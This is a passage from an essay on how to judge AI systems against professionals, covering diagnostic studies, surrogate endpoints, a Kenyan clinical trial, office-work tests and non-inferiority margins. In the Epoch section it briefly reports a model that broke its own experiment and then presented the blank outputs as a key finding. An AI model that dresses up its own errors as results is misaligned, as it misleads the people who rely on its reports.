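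A trial that could support the headline would have three arms: Therabot, human therapists and a waiting list. The EMA says that comparing a new treatment with both an active comparator and a placebo is scientifically the best way to study relative efficacy. Despite the usual ethical objection to placebos, it might accept such a trial for a slowly progressing disease if a short delay in treatment does no lasting harm, and investigators can treat the placebo patients afterwards. Waiting-list trials already work much like that. Adding therapists would cost more, but the trial would then measure the difference the headline is about.

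### MAI-DxO and the doctors without reference works

Microsoft's MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) has one language model play a panel of five doctors. One role, for instance, keeps a ranked list of possible diagnoses, while another looks for evidence against the leading one. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) tested it on 304 difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published for teaching. Each case began with a summary of two or three sentences. The AI system or a human doctor then asked questions and ordered tests, and a second language model answered from the full case file. A third model graded the final diagnosis against the published one.

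The comparator was a group of 21 physicians from the United States and Britain with a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. They attempted only the 56 most recent cases, about 36 each, and were right 19.9% of the time. The best scored 41%. MAI-DxO, running on OpenAI's o3 model, scored about 80% in a version that limited spending on tests and 85.5% in its most accurate version. Microsoft announced that its system was four times as accurate as doctors. The AI's figures covered all 304 cases, but this did not inflate its lead, since AI systems tended to do better on the 56 cases the doctors saw.

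Nori and colleagues told the doctors not to use search engines, language models or any other online source of medical information. They were concerned that doctors could find the answers by searching, since the original cases are online, and that the AI-written summaries some search engines now show might give hints. They also wanted to measure the doctors' "intrinsic diagnostic capabilities" rather than the quality of whatever chatbot the doctors consulted.

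Critics thought this made the contest unfair. Mind Matters (2025) reported that one doctor, Dominic Ng, had accused Microsoft of rigging the test in favour of its AI. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* pointed out that the physicians were all generalists who could not consult colleagues, textbooks or AI, or refer patients to specialists. Nori and colleagues concede most of this. They describe the human result as a "first-order approximation" and accept that doctors in practice look things up and refer complex cases.

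The worry about leaked answers was reasonable, but it didn't justify so broad a ban. The researchers could have supplied offline textbooks, or blocked only the journal's website and the search engines that show AI summaries. The study had both of the faults that ICH warns about. Taking away a doctor's reference works is like giving the established drug at too low a dose, and giving generalists cases that a hospital would send to specialists is like recruiting patients whom the drug is unlikely to help. The instructions may also have encouraged the doctors to rush. They had no time limit, but the researchers asked them to complete as many cases as possible, and they spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each.

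Microsoft addressed part of the criticism in the version that *Science* published in October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them, while MAI-DxO scored 83%. If the doctors in the two conditions were otherwise similar, access to references raised their scores by about 14 points. It reduced the AI's lead from 61 points to 47, so the original restriction explains only part of the lead. Doctors finding published cases online can't explain the remaining gap, since that would have raised the human score.

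The new version also included cases closer to a generalist's usual work. ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026) reports that on 325 records of emergency department admissions, Microsoft's MAI-DxO was right in 80.3% of cases and the doctors in 46.8%. Depending on the comparison, MAI-DxO is 3.8 times as accurate as doctors (difficult cases, no references), 2.3 times (difficult cases, with references) or 1.7 times (emergency cases). Its score hardly changes across the three, so nearly all of the variation comes from whether the doctors could use references and which cases they saw.

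None of these comparisons included specialists or teams. In the preprint, Nori and colleagues ask whether such a system should be compared with an individual physician or with a hospital's whole range of generalists and specialists. The question is especially relevant to their most accurate version, which runs several simulated panels in parallel and has another panel choose among their answers. That version was compared with individual general practitioners who could not consult anyone.

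A lone generalist can still be the right comparator for some decisions. In a remote clinic with no specialist, a generalist with a few reference works may be the best option patients have, and Nori and colleagues mention such places as likely to benefit. The *Science* results are fairly direct evidence for using AI there, except that they came from case files rather than patients. They are much weaker evidence that a teaching hospital could replace its diagnostic teams.

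The preprint also compares MAI-DxO with o3 alone, a comparison that news reports mostly ignored. Without the orchestrator, o3 was right in 78.6% of cases and ordered tests worth $7,850 per case. The standard version of MAI-DxO was right in 81.9%, which was not a statistically significant improvement, and cut the cost to $4,735. This may be the more useful result for a hospital whose doctors already have a good chatbot. It suggests that most of the accuracy came from the underlying model and that the orchestrator mainly made the work-up cheaper.

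### Equal conditions or realistic ones

Microsoft's wish to measure what doctors can do on their own has a respectable basis in cognitive science. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone argues that researchers often misread differences between people and machines because the two face different constraints. Competence is what a system knows or can do, and performance is what it shows under test conditions. A person who fails an oral exam because of a sore throat has a performance problem. Firestone wants researchers to remove or equalise such constraints before they conclude that one side lacks an ability.

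Researchers can equalise constraints in three ways, and Firestone's examples come from image recognition. The first is to give the machine human limits. Human eyes see sharply only near the centre of gaze, so researchers can blur a machine's input in a similar way. The second is to give people the machine's limits. An image classifier has to choose from a fixed list of labels, while a person can say that a picture looks like static. Classifiers sometimes give confident labels to pictures that look like meaningless patterns. When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from labels too, and asked them to guess the machine's answer, they picked the machine's label more often than chance would predict. The confident labels may therefore be weaker evidence than they seem that classifiers see nothing like we do. The third way is to adapt the task to each side so that both face the same underlying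 problem.

Doctors and AI systems used the same interface and neither could look anything up, which is one argument for the ban on reference works. But the language model had been trained on a large amount of medical writing and could draw on it throughout the test, so the ban took away from doctors something that the model, in effect, still had. A defender of the ban could reply that doctors have had years of training too, and that memory is part of the ability under test. Both sides can appeal to equal conditions, because the phrase leaves open which conditions have to be equal.

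In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* (2023), the philosopher Cameron Buckner warns of the opposite bias, arguing that critics often hold machines to a standard that people don't meet. For instance, they complain that neural networks need huge numbers of examples, but they count a child's encounter with a dog as a single example, even though the child sees the dog from many angles as it moves. They also call networks inscrutable, although people's explanations of their own decisions often turn out to be made up. Buckner calls this habit of measuring other minds against an exaggerated picture of our own "anthropofabulation".

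This reply also applies to some criticism of MAI-DxO. Nobody has measured how a team of specialists with unlimited time, which may seem the right comparator, would do on these cases, and many patients never see such a team. Graders need an established diagnosis to mark answers against, so a case that no doctor involved could solve is unlikely to be in the test. If critics took the published record of these cases as the human score, it would be close to 100% because of how the cases were selected.

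The standards of clinical trials help resolve this dispute. When the aim is to choose a treatment, the comparator should be whatever patients would otherwise get. A hospital considering MAI-DxO will use both doctors and AI systems at their best, so it has no reason to take away its doctors' reference works or blur the scans an AI system reads to make the contest equal. Firestone's advice is instead useful for finding out whether a machine has an ability at all or where its errors come from. The problem arises when a study uses conditions suited to those questions but is publicized as evidence about medical practice.

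Buckner's warning, by contrast, applies to both purposes. The human comparator has to be a group of real people whose measured results include their mistakes. This also rules out artificially weakened humans, so it counts against the first MAI-DxO comparison as much as against a comparison with an imaginary perfect team.

Even the rule of comparing AI with the care patients would otherwise get leaves room for argument, because that care differs between places and changes over time. Doctors working without AI were typical in 2020 and are less so now. Microsoft's next study, with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, avoids some of the guesswork. According to EconoTimes, patients there will interact with MAI-DxO, and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent evaluations. If those physicians have their usual records, tools and colleagues, the study will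 compare the system with the care the same patients would have received without it.

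## Choosing what to measure

The Boston study will compare an AI system's assessments of patients with those of physicians. But people go to hospital to get better, and a correct diagnosis helps only if somebody acts on it and the treatment works. A study that counts correct diagnoses and one that counts recoveries can therefore produce different results for the same system.

### From a model's output to a person's health

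The primary endpoint determines a trial's main conclusion. Most trials also have secondary endpoints, such as side effects, costs or patients' opinions, which investigators usually treat as supporting evidence.

A composite endpoint counts a patient as soon as any one of several events occurs, such as a heart attack, a stroke or death. This gives the trial more events to count, so it needs fewer patients. But the most common event, often the mildest, can dominate the result. A drug that prevented many short hospital stays could look good even if it caused a few extra deaths.

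A surrogate endpoint stands in for the outcome people care about. Drug companies measure blood pressure, for instance, because strokes may take years to happen. Most of the medical results described so far rest on surrogates, such as the share of correct diagnoses or a score on a marking scheme. A grader's preference between two answers is a surrogate too. These measures belong to different links in a chain:

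| Link | Example of an endpoint | What can go wrong before the next link |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | The AI names the right disease | The user leaves out a symptom, or ignores the answer |
| The user's action | The clinician prescribes the right drug | The patient can't afford it, or would have recovered anyway |
| The person's outcome | The patient is well after two weeks | |

The losses at each step from detecting a mistake to improving a patient's health multiply. Suppose clinicians make a mistake with 200 of every 1,000 patients. An AI checker flags 160 of the mistakes, the clinicians correct half of those, and one in twenty of the corrected mistakes would have affected the patient's health. The checker catches 80% of the mistakes but changes the outcome for only 4 patients in 1,000.

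### When a surrogate is valid

People with lower blood pressure have fewer strokes, but that alone doesn't show that lowering blood pressure with a pill prevents strokes. ICH's *Statistical Principles* lists three kinds of evidence for using a surrogate, such as blood pressure, in place of the outcome: a biological reason to expect a link, studies in which the surrogate predicts the outcome, and trials in which a treatment's effect on the surrogate matched its effect on the outcome. The third is the hardest to get because it requires trials that have already measured the outcome. ICH also warns that a link found with one drug may not hold for a drug that works differently.

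The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a stricter test in 1989. If Z is the treatment, S the surrogate and T the true outcome, P(T | S, Z) should equal P(T | S). Once we know a patient's result on the surrogate, knowing which treatment they had should not improve our prediction of the true outcome. The condition fails if the treatment also affects the outcome without acting through the surrogate, for example through a side effect.

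The best-known failure of a surrogate involved heart drugs. People with frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so in the 1980s doctors prescribed encainide and flecainide, which suppress the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial first checked that the drugs suppressed each patient's extra beats, then randomly assigned 1,498 patients to continue with one of them or take a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. Extra beats had a plausible link to death and predicted it well, but suppressing them did not save lives, and the drugs themselves killed people.

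A surrogate outcome in a trial of AI can fail in the same way. Clinics that keep thorough notes may have healthier patients because they also have more staff, and software that improves the notes doesn't add staff. The software may also raise false alarms, prompt unnecessary tests or let clinicians' skills fade, and a score for notes or diagnoses wouldn't measure those harms.

### Chatbots in the hands of the public

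One large study measured how much accuracy is lost between a chatbot's own answers and the decisions of people who use it. For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom between August and October 2024. Each participant read up to two of ten short scenarios, which ranged from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and imagined being the patient. They chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered. For each scenario, doctors had already agreed on the right level of care and listed the relevant conditions.

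The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's.

Given the full text of the scenarios, the models alone named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right level of care less than 44.2% of the time. They were significantly worse at naming conditions than the control group, whose odds of success were 1.76 times as high. If a third of chatbot users named a relevant condition, then about 47% of the control group did.

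The transcripts show that the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of cases when talking with participants, instead of 95%, partly because people left out information. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and the user added symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. The models' advice was also inconsistent. Two people described the same brain bleed in very similar words, and a model told one of them to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

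Users then had to choose among the suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions that users wrote down, 38.7% were correct, so users could barely tell good suggestions from bad ones.

Some of the fall from 95% may come from the scoring. An answer counted as correct if any condition listed was a match, which favors long lists, and participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average. For level of care, Bean and colleagues found no significant difference between any chatbot group and the control group. But with 600 answers in each group, the 95% confidence interval extends more than 5 points on either side of the observed difference, so a small benefit or harm remains possible.

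The study also tested two cheaper surrogates. The first was a set of medical licensing exam questions on the same conditions. Models sometimes scored above 80% on these questions when people using the models scored below 20% on the corresponding scenarios. For the second, Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with language models that played patients. These simulated users named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real users, and their scores on the ten scenarios showed no relationship to real users' scores. A company that tested its chatbot on simulated patients would have learned little about which scenarios confuse the public.

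All three models are now obsolete. Newer ones may be better at asking about missing symptoms, but the study can't show whether they are. A higher exam score wouldn't show it either, because these users' difficulties didn't come from gaps in the models' knowledge.

### An AI checker in Nairobi's clinics

In much of Kenya, patients see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma and often no senior colleague to ask. The company Penda Health gave its clinical officers an assistant called AI Consult. As an officer types notes, GPT-4o reads them and shows a green, yellow or red signal, with advice if it finds a problem. The officer is free to ignore the advice.

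Penda and OpenAI, which makes the model, partnered on an earlier study of the tool, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025). *AI tool cuts diagnostic errors by 16% in Kenyan clinics, study finds* (Muriuki, 2025) reports that the study covered about 40,000 visits and that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. These figures don't measure whether any patient was healthier.

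*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 9,691 patients enrolled at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. The trial randomised the 103 clinical officers rather than the patients, because officers who treated patients in both arms would probably have used what the AI had taught them on the control patients. Fifty-two officers had AI Consult and 51 used the same record system without it.

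The primary endpoint was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that a patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or had a safety event. Safety events included deaths, missed diagnoses and inappropriate prescriptions, so this composite endpoint mixed clinicians' mistakes with harm to patients. Researchers who didn't know which arm patients were in telephoned them on days 3 and 14, and a panel of six Kenyan family physicians judged the reported events.

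AI Consult clearly improved the notes. When the panel reviewed 2,000 visits, officers with the tool had about 1.7 times the odds of a better rating for their diagnoses, treatment plans and completeness of notes. Korom had also found fewer errors earlier. But the notes are a questionable surrogate in this trial because AI Consult worked on them directly and officers could copy its suggestions into them, so a better note may reflect better care or just better writing. The trial found no clear change in prescribing, which affects patients more directly. The adjusted odds ratio for correct use of antibiotics was 0.86, with an interval from 0.48 to 1.55, which is too wide for a firm conclusion.

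Officers often failed to act on the advice. The panel examined 1,000 of the AI's outputs behind red alerts and rated 918 definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. The officers followed 195 fully, 573 in part and 232 not at all. The panel considered the officers' actions clinically justified in only 284 cases.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI arm and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control arm. After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds ratio was 0.77 in favour of AI Consult, with an interval from 0.55 to 1.08. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reported this as a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. Readers could easily miss that the raw failure rate was slightly higher in the AI arm and that the decrease appears only after adjustment.

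The adjustment is a normal part of analysing such a trial. The result probably reversed because the arms were unevenly spread across the clinics. The busiest clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI arm and 401 in the control arm, so the AI arm may have had more patients in clinics where treatment fails more often. Within individual clinics, 14 of the 16 estimates favoured AI Consult.

Agweyu and colleagues estimate 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 13 fewer to 1 more. This interval rules out a large benefit but not a useful one, especially for a tool that costs 4 cents per patient. They had planned the trial to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%, which was optimistic for a tool whose advice officers could ignore. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. A standard calculation with the trial's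 assumptions gives roughly that number for a fall from 2% to 1.75%.

### Whether a doctor should supervise the AI

*Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, the *JAMA* essay by Ezekiel Emanuel, Vinod Khosla and their co-authors, appeared six weeks after the Kenyan paper. They forecast that in the cognitive parts of medicine, AI alone will provide better care than physicians, whether or not the physicians use AI. They argue that generative AI already "rivals or outperforms" licensed physicians at five tasks: gathering information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines and managing chronic disease. Their evidence is a review of articles on AI in medicine published since January 2024. They also expect the gap to widen as models improve and doctors who rely on them lose their skills.

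Their best argument concerns supervision. Suppose an AI system is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, and a doctor changes 100 of its answers. If 30 changes correct an error, 50 replace a correct answer with a wrong one and 20 swap one wrong answer for another, 880 of the final answers are right. A supervisor helps only if they correct more answers than they spoil. As the AI improves, it leaves fewer errors to correct and more correct answers to spoil, so a doctor whose judgement stays the same will eventually make the results worse.

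There is some evidence for this. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists with AI read chest X-rays no better than radiologists without it, and both groups did worse than the AI alone. In Nairobi, the panel approved of most of the AI's red alerts and disapproved of most of the officers' responses. But the doctors in the trial by Everett and colleagues did better with AI than without it. Supervisors who learn when to defer to the AI could also still add something.

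The American Medical Association, which represents US doctors, disagrees with the essay's idea of what medicine is. Its chief executive, John Whyte, says in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* that "simply performing a diagnostic test" isn't the practice of medicine. Under the association's new framework for the age of AI, doctors remain responsible for human connection, clinical judgement and the proper use of technology. Whyte also asked whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency room.

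Many people would say no, but their answer doesn't tell us who would survive more often. Whyte's first point is more useful. If human contact makes patients more likely to describe an embarrassing symptom or finish a course of tablets, a test of diagnostic accuracy will miss that benefit, but a trial that measures patients' health should detect it. Emanuel and his co-authors limit their claim to cognitive tasks, so they could accept that these other parts of care matter. They would then have to show that a health system can hand the cognitive tasks to AI without losing the others.

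*Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* uses Avedis Donabedian's division of health care quality into structure (what a hospital has, such as staff and equipment), process (what its clinicians do) and outcome (what happens to the patients). Ranji, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, argues that decades of work on quality improvement have shown that doing better on measurable processes doesn't necessarily mean better care. US hospitals, for example, once had to report how many pneumonia patients received antibiotics within four hours of arrival, and some doctors responded by giving antibiotics to people who turned out not to have pneumonia.

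All five of the essay's tasks are processes, and Ranji points out that much of the evidence comes from simulated patients. He cites the Kenyan trial, where "the process improved, but the outcome did not." That goes too far, since the trial's interval is compatible with 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients. Whether the outcome improved is unknown. The trial also tested clinicians with AI, not AI alone, so Emanuel and his co-authors could blame the disappointing result on clinicians who ignored good advice.

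Even so, Ranji's main argument holds. Whether a doctor's corrections count as mistakes depends on the endpoint researchers choose. If a doctor overrules the AI's textbook treatment because the patient can't afford it, a panel that checks treatment against guidelines will give the doctor a lower score, even though the patient may do better. To settle the dispute, researchers would have to run a trial that includes an AI-only arm and count how many patients recover.

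### Benchmark scores and office work

Similarly, employers can look up a model's benchmark score, but they want to know whether the model can do a job. Epoch AI tested how well benchmark scores predict this by giving models its own staff's work.

Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the first round in October. Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres and the design of research projects. Each model had about the same background information as a new employee, its own workspace and a Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help. Graders checked the work against the standards Epoch sets for its staff.

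In that round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both met 65% of the standards on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, explain that this is still a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer-length limit so low that 22% of runs returned nothing, then presented the blanks as a key finding about the models it was testing.

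The second round, in November, used newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra, which averaged 65%, but the two roughly tie on benchmarks, as measured by Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*. In October, GPT-6 Astra was 3 points ahead of Fable 5.1 on the index, but they tied on the staff work. The index was a poor guide to which of two leading models would do better work, though it may still separate strong models from weak ones, since open-weight models struggled even with well-defined tasks.

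The test's result also depends on the endpoint. GPT-6.2 Astra met 65% of the standards but could take over none of the tasks. An employer who plans to correct the model's drafts may care about the share of standards met, but one who wants to stop checking them needs to know how many tasks it could take over.

The finding that no model passed any task is limited by how the tasks were chosen and what counted as passing. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If testers remove each task once a model can do it, the remaining tasks will all be ones that models fail. The employee standard is also a fixed threshold rather than a measured human score, and a new employee's first draft might not meet it either.

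### Decisions that a surrogate can support

Waiting for patients' outcomes added little to the length of the Kenyan trial. The researchers enrolled all their patients in twelve weeks and followed each for two weeks, but the paper appeared eleven months after they enrolled the last one. Bean and colleagues collected their data in eight weeks and published sixteen months later. Faster analysis and publication would remove most of the delay that makes trials seem too slow for AI, without any change of endpoint.

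Rare outcomes are harder to measure. At the Kenyan trial's pace, the same 16 clinics would take more than three years to enroll 139,000 patients, although 160 clinics of the same size could do it in about four months. Running the model for half of those patients would cost less than $3,000 at 4 cents each. Telephoning all 139,000 patients would cost far more, but a health system with good electronic records could count deaths and hospital admissions from those records instead. If the system already plans to introduce the tool gradually, it can choose at random which clinics get the tool first.

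Researchers can also choose a surrogate more closely tied to the patient's health. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) studied health workers at two Nigerian clinics. They wrote a care plan for each patient and could revise it after feedback from a language model. Physicians at the clinics judged the original and revised plans without knowing which was which. The researchers also used laboratory tests, which can reveal that a diagnosis is wrong even when it looks convincing in the notes. Trials of breast screening similarly count interval cancers, which appear between one screening and the next.

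A surrogate measure is enough for some decisions. If a model gives bad advice even when it has all the facts, a developer can drop it without testing it on patients. A developer can also use accuracy to choose which of several versions to put into a trial, or to check that an update hasn't made a system worse. In some office work, the output is almost the same as the outcome. If a company needs a chart and an editor accepts the one the model made, there is little left to measure.

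Other decisions can rest temporarily on a surrogate. Under its accelerated approval programme, the FDA lets companies sell some drugs for serious diseases based on a surrogate that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. The company has to run a trial to confirm the benefit, and the FDA can withdraw the drug if the trial doesn't confirm it. A health system could introduce an AI checker on the same terms, provided it keeps a control group long enough to find out whether patients benefit.

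Axios reports that the FDA has also discussed assessing generative AI devices somewhat as regulators assess physicians. Doctors qualify partly through exams, which are surrogates for patient outcomes, but they then work for years under people who can see what happens to their patients. A licensing exam for AI would not include those years of supervision. Removing the doctor altogether calls for evidence about patient outcomes, because by the time a rare harm shows up in the records, the staff who might have prevented it may have left.

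## Setting the non-inferiority margin

After choosing an endpoint, investigators have to set the non-inferiority margin, which is how far an AI system may fall short of people on that endpoint and still pass. The same results can pass at one margin and fail at another, so drug regulators expect sponsors to derive the margin in two steps and justify each.

### From the comparator's effect to a margin

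The first step is to estimate the comparator's whole effect over placebo from earlier trials. The FDA calls this effect M1. A new drug that falls short of the comparator by M1 may be no better than placebo. M2 is the largest loss of effect that doctors and patients would accept, and it is normally smaller than M1. People often express M2 as the share of M1 that the new drug has to preserve, as the health economics consultancy YHEC (2021) does.

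In an example from the EMA, earlier trials found that a drug beat placebo by 13 points on some scale, with a 95% interval from 10 to 16. The true effect could be as small as 10, so the margin can't be larger than 10. If the sponsor also has to preserve at least 60% of the benefit, the new drug may lose at most 40% of it. The margin is then (1 − q) × L = 0.4 × 10 = 4 points, where q is the share to preserve and L is the lower limit of the old interval. In a new trial, the new drug is 5 points better than the old one, with an interval from −1 to 11. That doesn't show superiority, but the whole interval is above −4, so the new drug is non-inferior.

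A drug can pass one limit and fail the other. *Current issues in non-inferiority trials* (Fleming, 2007) discusses a trial of bivalirudin in nearly 6,000 patients who were having blocked heart arteries opened. Compared with the standard drug, placebo raised the odds of death, a heart attack or an urgent repeat procedure by a factor of 1.82, with an interval from 1.40 to 2.32. M1 is the lower end of that interval, an odds ratio of 1.40. Because odds ratios multiply, the margin that preserves half the benefit is the square root of M1, which Fleming gives as 1.19. The odds ratio for bivalirudin against the standard drug was 1.09, with an interval from 0.90 to 1.32. The upper limit is below 1.40, so bivalirudin is probably better than placebo. But it is above 1.19, so bivalirudin may lose more than half of the standard drug's benefit.

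Statisticians call this the fixed-margin approach, because investigators turn the old trials into a single number before the new trial starts. The synthesis approach instead combines old and new results into one estimate of the new drug's effect over placebo. In the EMA's example, both approaches estimate that effect as 5 + 13 = 18 points, but they combine the standard errors (3.06 for the new trial and 1.53 for the old ones) differently. The fixed-margin approach in effect adds them, which gives an interval from 9.0 to 27.0. The synthesis approach takes the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives a narrower interval, from 11.3 to 24.7. A trial can therefore succeed with fewer patients under the synthesis approach, but that approach has no built-in allowance for old results that no longer apply. It also produces no margin in units that a patient could judge. A claim that AI matches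 doctors depends on such a judgement, so it needs a fixed margin.

### The constancy assumption

Both approaches assume that the comparator works as well in the new trial as it did in the old ones. Fleming explains this constancy assumption with the antibiotic vancomycin. It once cured many infections, but some bacteria have become resistant. If researchers compare a new antibiotic with vancomycin in patients with resistant infections, they may find no difference between the two because neither works.

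A change in the difficulty of the cases can have the same result in a study of AI. Suppose an earlier study found that nurses judged the urgency of 90% of messages correctly, while patients judged 70% of their own messages correctly. The nurses' effect is 20 points, and a team that wants to preserve 60% of it sets a margin of 8 points (leaving sampling error aside). The messages in the new trial happen to be easier, so that patients would score 92% and nurses 96%. A system that scores 90% is 6 points behind the nurses and would pass in a large trial, even though it does 2 points worse than patients would on their own.

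Professionals' use of AI can also make an old margin obsolete. If the nurses in the new trial use a chatbot and those in the old study didn't, the team derived its margin from a different comparator. The nurses' scores may go up, or go down if they follow bad advice or lose practice. Patients without a nurse may also now ask a chatbot instead of searching the web. If this raises the patients' own score from 70% to 84%, nurses who still score 90% add only 6 points, and a margin of 8 points is again larger than the nurses' whole effect.

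The EMA wants a stricter margin when a sponsor expects such changes. After the trial, the sponsor should compare the comparator's results with its earlier results. If they differ, the original margin may no longer be usable.

### What a lost point of accuracy costs

In a study of AI, the equivalent of a placebo is what would happen without either the professional or the system. For medical advice, people may use a search engine at home, like the control group in the study by Bean and colleagues. For a multiple-choice test with four options, they would guess, which scores 25% on average.

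Beating this alternative is usually not enough. Suppose nurses flag 92% of urgent messages, while flagging half of all messages at random would catch 50%. M1 is the difference, 42 points, and preserving half of it gives a margin of 21 points. A system could then miss 210 more of every 1,000 urgent messages than nurses do and still pass. The EMA warns against this reasoning, because a comparator's large effect over placebo doesn't make a large loss acceptable. The sponsor has to consider what the loss would mean for patients.

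It makes more sense to base the margin on the consequences of lost accuracy. For example, a group of practices might receive 10,000 urgent messages a year. Each percentage point of lost accuracy would delay the reply to 100 more of them, and if 2% of delays lead to an avoidable hospital admission, each point adds two admissions a year. If the practices and their patients would tolerate at most four more admissions a year, the margin is 2 points. Without knowing how often a delay leads to an admission, they can't judge whether 2 points is strict or lax.

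Each type of error also needs its own margin. If 50 of 1,000 messages are urgent, a system could miss 10 more of them than the nurses do but sort 10 more routine messages correctly. Its overall accuracy would equal the nurses', but its accuracy on urgent messages, which matters most, would be 20 percentage points lower.

The EMA calls it bad practice to choose a margin to fit the number of cases investigators can collect. They may be tempted to do so because halving the margin roughly quadruples the number of cases needed. If no feasible trial could rule out a loss that matters, the sponsor should admit that it can't show non-inferiority.

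### Whether lower cost or wider access justifies a wider margin

An AI system may be available at night or cost a small fraction of a nurse's wage, and some patients would accept a few more errors in return. Fleming thinks whether a margin is acceptable depends on everything known about the two treatments, including safety, convenience and possibly cost. In the bivalirudin trial, for example, a loss as large as the 1.19 margin would have meant about 1.25 more heart attacks per 100 patients, against 1.7 fewer major bleeds.

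The EMA is stricter. It accepts that a real advantage elsewhere may justify a modest loss of efficacy, but it won't let a sponsor widen the margin in advance for an advantage the sponsor only assumes. The sponsor should make that advantage an endpoint and demonstrate it, and regulators will weigh the two results together.

This caution makes sense for claims about access. Suppose 1,000 patients send urgent messages but the nurses have time to read only 600. They flag 92% of those, or 552, and the other 400 patients get no reply that day. A system that reads all 1,000 and flags 85% catches 850, so patients as a whole are much better off despite the 7-point shortfall. But if the nurses keep their 600 and the system reads the remaining 400, they catch 892 between them. Wider access justifies a wide margin for the 400 patients who would otherwise get no reply. The 600 whose messages the nurses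 would have read get a worse service if the system replaces the nurses, unless something else makes up for it.

Lower costs benefit whoever pays for the service, but they help patients only if the savings are spent on their care. A health system that wants a wider non-inferiority margin because AI is cheaper should say where the savings will go, and then check that they went there.

### Who should set the margin

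Data can establish M1, but M2 is a judgement about how much loss of benefit people should have to accept. Citeline's *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes* reports that drug companies complained that the FDA's 2010 draft defined M2 "vaguely" and "subjectively", and that the final version didn't offer a new definition. No formula gives the number of extra heart attacks that a more convenient drug is worth, so it is hard to see what definition would have satisfied them. Regulators have also disagreed about how to set the margin. EFSPI, a European federation of statisticians who work in the drug industry, pointed out in its comments on the FDA's draft that European rules at the time rejected margins set as a percentage of the comparator's effect. The EMA's new draft accepts such a percentage for showing that a drug beats placebo, but not as a clinical justification.

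Whoever sets the margin may have a stake in it, since a wide margin favours an AI company and a narrow one favours the profession it hopes to replace. Even M1 is open to manipulation. Fleming describes a trial that compared the cancer drug pemetrexed with docetaxel. Two earlier trials had tested docetaxel in four comparisons, with nearly 600 patients in total, but the sponsor estimated docetaxel's effect from only one comparison, leaving out five sixths of the patients. The sponsor could defend this choice because only that comparison used the right dose without other active drugs in the control group, but it also knew that the excluded results were much less favourable. An AI company could likewise search published studies of doctors for one that allowed a wide margin.

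The EMA recommends consulting experts or patients' representatives, especially when there is little evidence. For AI, the people affected by the errors should have the most influence over M2, after clinicians have explained the consequences to them. The developer can supply data but shouldn't choose M2.

### MASAI and "12% fewer" cancers

In the Swedish MASAI trial, the margin was a 20% increase in interval cancers, including those found within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. In the AI arm, software determined whether one radiologist or the usual two read each mammogram, and it helped the radiologists detect cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trial randomised 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022 and excluded 19 of them from the analysis.

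The rate of interval cancers was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, or about 82 and 93 women. The ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper limit was below the 1.20 allowed by the 20% margin, so AI-supported reading was non-inferior, though it would have failed with a 15% margin.

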